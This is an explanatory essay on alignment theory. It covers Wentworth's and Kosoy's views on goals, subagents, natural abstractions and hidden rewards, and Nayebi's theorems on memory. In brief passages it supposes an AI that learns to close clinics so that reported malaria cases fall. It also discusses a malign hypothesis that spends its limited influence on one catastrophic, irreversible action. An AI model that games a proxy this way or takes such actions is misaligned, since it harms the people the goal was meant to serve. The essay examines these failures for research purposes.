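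Even a perfect reconstruction of the probabilities is not enough to work out what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Nayebi shows this with an example of the following form. In one world, a hidden coin flip determines whether a gate opens, whatever the agent does. In another, the flip determines which action opens the gate, pulling a lever or leaving it alone. In both worlds the gate opens half the time, with or without a pull. But if it has just opened without one, a pull would have made no difference in the first world and would have kept the gate shut in the second.

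The theorems about memory come closer to describing internal structure. Suppose a rat sees a red or a green light and then walks to a junction that always looks the same. Food is on the left 80% of the time after red and 20% of the time after green. If the rat's memory is the same after both lights, it must bet on "left" with the same probability, and its regret averages 37.5% whatever that probability is. A rat that does better must have a memory that depends on the light's color. Nayebi proves a general version, in which an agent with low regret can't too often have the same memory after histories that call for opposite, confident bets. Nayebi also requires the tests here to include enough fairly predictable outcomes of both kinds, so that an agent can't succeed by always making the same bet.

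These bets reveal which outcome the agent treats as more likely, but the agent makes the same choice whether it gives that outcome a 60% or a 90% chance. To recover the probabilities, Nayebi lets the agent choose between betting on an outcome and entering a lottery with known odds, and varies those odds. The changing ticket price in the rain example for Wentworth's Gooder Regulator Theorem served the same purpose.

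The conclusion about memory does concern the inside of the agent, but it only requires the memory to preserve certain distinctions in some form, which a table indexed by the entire history would do. Nayebi also derives "informational modularity" from tests that fall into separate groups. This requires the memory to preserve the distinctions each group needs, but a single memory without separate parts could do that for every group, so the result is much weaker than the separate modules Wentworth hopes to derive. A further result shows that two agents whose regret vanishes on the same tests have equivalent memories, up to relabelling, if neither remembers more than the tests require. Like the Gooder Regulator Theorem, this result assumes that an agent remembers no more than it needs. The goals are also assumed, since they come from the tests, so none of these theorems shows what an agent would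 pursue if nobody assigned it a goal.

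## Goals, natural abstractions and finding agents in the world

The theorems about memory and world models assume that someone else has set the agent's goals. Wentworth and Kosoy both want a theory that also covers people and other agents with goals of their own, but they differ over what form such goals take. They have discussed parts of this with each other in reviews and comments on Wentworth's essays.

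### One utility function or several

In a financial market, each trader may have fixed preferences, but the market as a whole also has an internal state, the division of wealth among the traders. After a boom, bold traders own a larger share, so the market accepts risks it would have refused a year earlier, even though no trader's preferences have changed. Economists often model a market as a *representative agent*, a single imaginary investor who would make the same trades, but in general no such investor exists. Wentworth thinks the same may be true of minds.

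A charity with two trustees, who must both approve any change of plan, illustrates the difficulty. Both trustees prefer 11,000 bed nets to 10,000, but the first prefers either number of nets to 5,000 courses of vaccine, while the second prefers the vaccine. If the charity holds 10,000 nets, it will swap them for 11,000. It will refuse to swap either number of nets for the vaccine, because the first trustee objects, or the vaccine for nets, because the second does. For an agent with a single utility function, refusing a swap in both directions means that the two options are equally good. The vaccine would then have to be as good as 10,000 nets and also as good as 11,000, which is impossible if 11,000 are better. Yet nobody can drain the charity's resources through a series of swaps, since every swap it accepts leaves both trustees better off.

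Wentworth calls the general version the subagents argument. When a system has internal state, the coherence theorems lead to *Pareto optimality* over several utility functions instead of to a single one, meaning no available change would benefit one subagent without harming another. In 2021 Wentworth wrote that this fits human values surprisingly well, and that many moral insights feel like trades between subagents that care about different things. He added that someone still had to combine the argument with a treatment of uncertainty.

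When the trustees don't know which offer will come, their vetoes can leave them both worse off. Suppose that tomorrow the charity is equally likely to hold 10,000 nets and be offered the vaccine in exchange, or to hold the vaccine and be offered 11,000 nets. With the vetoes it refuses both offers, so it ends up with either 10,000 nets or the vaccine. If the trustees agree today to accept both, it ends up with either the vaccine or 11,000 nets, and both trustees prefer that gamble. But a charity that accepts both offers is acting on a single ranking, which puts the vaccine above 10,000 nets and below 11,000. Selection could therefore turn a committee into something close to a single agent, provided its members can make binding agreements in advance. Traders often can't, because nobody sells contracts for most of the things that might happen.

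Kosoy would start from the single agent. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* she treats coherence theorems as evidence for expected utility and thinks it is a mistake to expect a watertight proof. She gives more weight to the theories that rest on expected utility, such as control theory and game theory. She doesn't think experiments on irrational behaviour show that people lack utility functions. She suspects that many of the results would not replicate, and she points out that people who learn about their own irrationality tend to change their behaviour, so the irrational behaviour probably wasn't part of what they wanted. She also argues that asking whether an AI is aligned with someone already presupposes that the person has fairly well-defined values. She compares these values to the sun's centre of mass, which is useful to astronomers even though it isn't perfectly well defined.

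Kosoy thinks that even if a person consists of several agents, they may behave like one, because agents that reason alike can find ways to cooperate. She would extend the model only once the simple version is well understood and clearly inadequate.

Under Kosoy's own definition of agency, the disagreement is smaller than it sounds. The utility functions in ADAM score whole histories, so a single utility function can reproduce the trustees' vetoes by taking account of what the charity held at the start. That makes the goal longer to describe, and ADAM subtracts the extra length. In practice, the disagreement then depends on how much longer a single goal has to be than a list of the subagents' goals, which nobody knows in the case of people.

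### What a goal is about

In one of Kosoy's examples, someone who donates to fight malaria wants fewer people to have the disease, not just fewer reports of it. The true number of infections is a *latent variable*, a quantity that a model includes but the observer has to infer. In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth (2020) argues that human values depend mostly on latent variables in our own world models.

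The donor cares about the actual number, but what to count depends on the donor's concepts, which may be wrong. The word "malaria" comes from the Italian for "bad air", which people used to blame for the disease. A donor who still believed this would be wrong about the air but right that many of the fevers share a cause. An AI acting for that donor would have to work out that the useful part of the concept refers to a parasite. Other concepts refer to nothing, and Wentworth asks what an AI should do for someone who values the happiness of ghosts.

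According to Wentworth, we can value a number we never work out because we evaluate our models *lazily*, calculating only what a decision requires. If the total is a sum over districts and the donor is choosing between two projects in one of them, the donor only has to consider that district.

Simple ways of teaching an AI the goal have problems. If an AI asks the donor to rank possible worlds based on news reports from them, it may learn that the donor likes worlds with few reported cases, which it could bring about by closing clinics. It could ask the donor to rank its actions instead, but then the donor has to predict what those actions would do. Watching the donor's behaviour isn't enough either, because our choices reveal nothing about how much we value things they cannot affect. ADAM has the same limit. A policy includes what the donor would do in situations that never arise, so it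 contains more information than a record of past donations, but nothing about places that no available action could reach.

### Natural abstractions

An AI could find the donor's variables in its own model if its model and the donor's contained the same ones. The *natural abstraction hypothesis* is that they often will, because the world is structured so that a wide range of minds will converge on the same summaries of it.

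Wentworth's account of why starts with a gas. A litre of air contains more than 10^22 molecules, and collisions soon scramble the details of their motion. Almost nothing about the individual molecules makes a predictable difference far away, beyond a few quantities such as the pressure, volume and temperature in the ideal gas law, PV = nRT. In general, f(X) is an abstraction of some part of the world X if

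P(Y | X) = P(Y | f(X))

for every Y far away from X. Anyone making predictions about distant things can then discard X and keep the summary. Wentworth, in *Abstraction = Information at a Distance*, includes a numerical example in which the largest singular value of a covariance is about 5,000 times the next. This means that a single number carries nearly all of the shared variation.

The same reasoning applies to malaria. A patient's test result, lost wages and response to a drug depend on whether the parasite is present and roughly how much of it there is, but hardly at all on where each parasite is in the blood. Wentworth expects selection theorems to show that evolved agents reason in terms of such summaries and have goals that refer to them.

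Kosoy has written little about natural abstractions, but she discussed them with Wentworth in some detail. She first took him to mean that human values are themselves a natural abstraction. He replied that he is confident only that the *inputs* to human values are natural abstractions, since people agree far more about what a tree is than about what is good. With that correction, she thought the idea made sense as a claim about learning: an AI that has already learned a good set of concepts from plentiful unlabelled data needs fewer labelled examples to learn what someone values.

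A standard bound shows how many fewer examples a learner could need if it already has the right concepts. Suppose its error rate must be below 5% with 99% probability. About 139,000 examples are enough if the rule it has to learn takes 10,000 bits to describe in terms of raw pixels, but about 370 are enough if the rule takes 20 bits to describe in terms of concepts it already has.

Wentworth agreed with her reading, but they disagreed about a danger that remains however good the concepts are. Kosoy worries about hypotheses that predict everything correctly but include a wrong interpretation, for example that the donor's whole life is a performance hiding different values. Wentworth replied that a malign hypothesis loses influence whenever it departs from its best predictions, so it ends up with none. Kosoy answered that it could use its limited influence once, on a catastrophic and irreversible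 action. Her answer seems right where such actions are possible, and traps cause the same problem for regret bounds.

Kosoy goes further than Wentworth in one respect. She wrote in a separate comment that "agents" and "values" are natural concepts, because a relatively simple core structure explains how complicated cognitive machines work. This is compatible with Wentworth's caution, since the general concept of having values could be natural even if the particular things humans value are not.

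### Whether the abstractions depend on the observer

Critics of the hypothesis object that which summaries are useful depends on who is using them. People on a tropical island, for example, don't need a concept of snow. Current AI systems seem to share many of our concepts, but they learned from human-scale photographs, text and code that people produced, so the similarity may only reflect their training data.

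Wentworth accepts that an agent's needs affect which abstractions it uses, but he replies that the available abstractions are approximately discrete, with few near-misses between them. If so, the islanders might lack our concept of snow, but they would not have a slightly different one, and a rough indication would be enough to pick out the right concept. This would answer the point about needs but not the one about training data, which calls for tests on systems that learned from something other than human records.

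By 2025 Wentworth and his collaborator David Lorell had a theorem about when two agents must share a concept. In *Natural Latents*, they consider two agents that make the same predictions about some observations but may explain them with completely different latent variables. Each agent's latent variables must account for all the correlations between the separate parts of the data.

Suppose two doctors predict the results of blood films and antigen tests equally well. One thinks in terms of parasites, while the other has some unfamiliar theory of the blood. Suppose also that either test alone reveals with certainty whether the patient has the parasite. Once we know the second doctor's latent variables, the two test results must be independent. But if those variables left infection uncertain, the results would be correlated, because both would reveal it. So the second doctor's variables must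 determine whether the patient has the parasite, even if the doctor has no word for it. The theorem also tolerates small errors, which real tests would have.

The agents must also agree on how to divide the observations into parts. A commenter on *Natural Latents: The Concepts* had worried about a related circularity, in which we recognise dogs as a cluster by looking at fur and genomes, but know to look at those features only because we already have the concept of a dog. Wentworth and Lorell usually have in mind a division by time and place, which answers the worry fairly well because any agent in the same physical world could make it. But the mathematics does not require that division, and a different one can produce different latents.

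Another commenter worried that the world contains endless natural latents, most of them as unimportant as an obscure species of microbe. The reply was that some latents are natural over much larger regions of space and time than others. That helps pick out trees and malaria, but the size of the region is a poor guide to importance when someone cares about one particular person.

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), Wentworth identified natural abstraction as the point on which he disagrees with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent sceptic about aligning advanced AI. Yudkowsky replied that an AI's concepts will probably match ours to some extent for the purely predictive aspects of the natural world. Infection is a good candidate for such a concept. It is much less clear whether an AI would share concepts such as consent or dignity, which human values also depend on.

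### Rewards for things nobody observes

Kosoy reviewed *The Pointers Problem* and judged its question important but not very new. She mainly criticized the essay for assuming that the user has a fixed model of the world, whereas a real user learns. She argued that the user should be treated as having a prior over many models, and that the user's goal has to make sense in all of them.

The obvious shortcut of scoring each observation by the goal's average value, given that observation, has two problems. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* points out that a guarantee about this averaged score need not imply one about the world the agent is actually in. Suppose a report lists 200 cases of malaria, and clinics are equally likely to have found every case or only one in five. The true number is then either 200 or 1,000, but the average is 600, which is wrong either way. Agents with different senses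 would also have scores defined over different observations, so we could not ask whether they want the same thing.

Kosoy's alternative is a *hidden reward*. It starts with an *ontology*, a partial model of the things the goal refers to. The donor's ontology might record whether each person has malaria but not how people catch it. A function r gives each state of the ontology a reward, such as minus the number of people infected. Each hypothesis in the prior has its own, more detailed states and a map ι from those states to the ontology. The reward in a detailed state s is r(ι(s)).

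One hypothesis might be that bad air causes malaria, and another that a parasite carried by mosquitoes does. Both have a map that counts the infected, so the donor can switch from the first hypothesis to the second without changing goals. This resolves much of Wentworth's puzzle about how an agent can keep its goal after discovering that its model was wrong. The approach works less well when the ontology itself is wrong, because the ontology never changes. Kosoy would like ontologies that are compatible with anything the agent might observe, but finds it tricky to combine this with her other requirements.

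Hidden rewards are also harder to learn about. Suppose two hypotheses predict the same observations whatever the donor does, but differ on which of two programmes prevents more infections. The donor can't learn from experience which programme is better, even if every mistake is reversible.

Kosoy's framework requires a map from each hypothesis to the ontology, and the natural latents theorem gives conditions under which a translation between two models must exist. The two ideas seem to fit together, though neither author proposes combining them. Something like natural abstractions could explain why the maps exist, which Kosoy would otherwise have to assume. Wentworth would have a translation between concepts, but would still need something like her framework to explain how an agent with an uncertain model should pursue a goal stated in those concepts.

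Kosoy would have the AI help the donor by adopting the donor's prior as well as the donor's goal, so that relying on the AI is rational from the donor's point of view. The AI can still do better than the donor because it may have more sensors, more ways to act and a faster computer.

### Finding the agent

All of this assumes that we know which part of the world is the donor. AIXI avoids the issue by treating itself as separate from the world and judging hypotheses by how simply they describe its own inputs. Scientists instead look for simple descriptions of the world itself. The laws of physics are simple when stated in terms of particles and fields, but a law for the colours of points on someone's retina would be extremely complicated.

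Infra-Bayesian physicalism is Kosoy's attempt to remove the agent's privileged viewpoint. An agent's hypotheses are about which computations the universe is running, and its goals refer to those computations. This gives all agents a common ontology, but it also imposes the *monotonicity principle*, which Kosoy calls bizarre. The principle says, roughly, that running an additional computation can never make things worse by the agent's standards. If a person's suffering is a computation, such an agent could not want less suffering for its own sake. It could fight malaria to have more healthy life, but most people who donate to fight malaria also think the fevers are bad in themselves. Kosoy is unsure whether the framework applies to humans, and considers treating people as agents with a privileged viewpoint after all.

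Kosoy would combine physicalism with ADAM to make an *agent detector*. Given a hypothesis about the universe, physicalism would determine which computations are running, and ADAM would determine which of them are agents. This could help with questions about the donor that are hard to settle with cameras or other sensors. If we attach sensors to the donor's muscles, the AI might learn to attend to the sensors instead of the donor, and it is unclear whether the donor's outputs are muscle movements, nerve signals or silent thoughts. The detector would also detect animals and other AIs, so she suggests choosing the agent that had the closest two-way causal contact with the AI when it started up, such as a person in the same room who could read its screen.

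Wentworth begins with physics as a huge causal network that contains no built-in agents. He expects some chunks of it to abstract into models with the signature

(A → B) → A.

Here A is an action, B is an outcome, and A → B is a model that predicts the outcome of each action. The agent takes this model as input and returns an action. For example, when someone plays chess by post, only their moves reach the distant opponent, and "picks the move it predicts will lead to a win" summarises nearly everything about the player's billions of neurons that affects those moves.

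A giant lookup table of the same moves would produce the same letters, so the same abstract model would describe it from a distance. Information at a distance can therefore identify agent-like behaviour, but it cannot show that there is a planner inside, which is why Wentworth needs separate conditions on internal structure. Kosoy's detector might capture a little more of what happens inside, since she suspects that a version of ADAM for agents that can run programs internally would count some of our inner mental life as input and output.

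Wentworth's example of *E. coli* is a useful test for both methods. In the comments on his 2021 follow-up, he asked in what sense the bacterium approximates an expected utility maximiser and a rock doesn't. ADAM gives the rock a score near zero, but the score for the bacterium's swimming would not be much higher. The bacterium keeps going while the sugar concentration rises and turns in a random direction when it falls. A rule that short cannot have a high score, however well it finds sugar.
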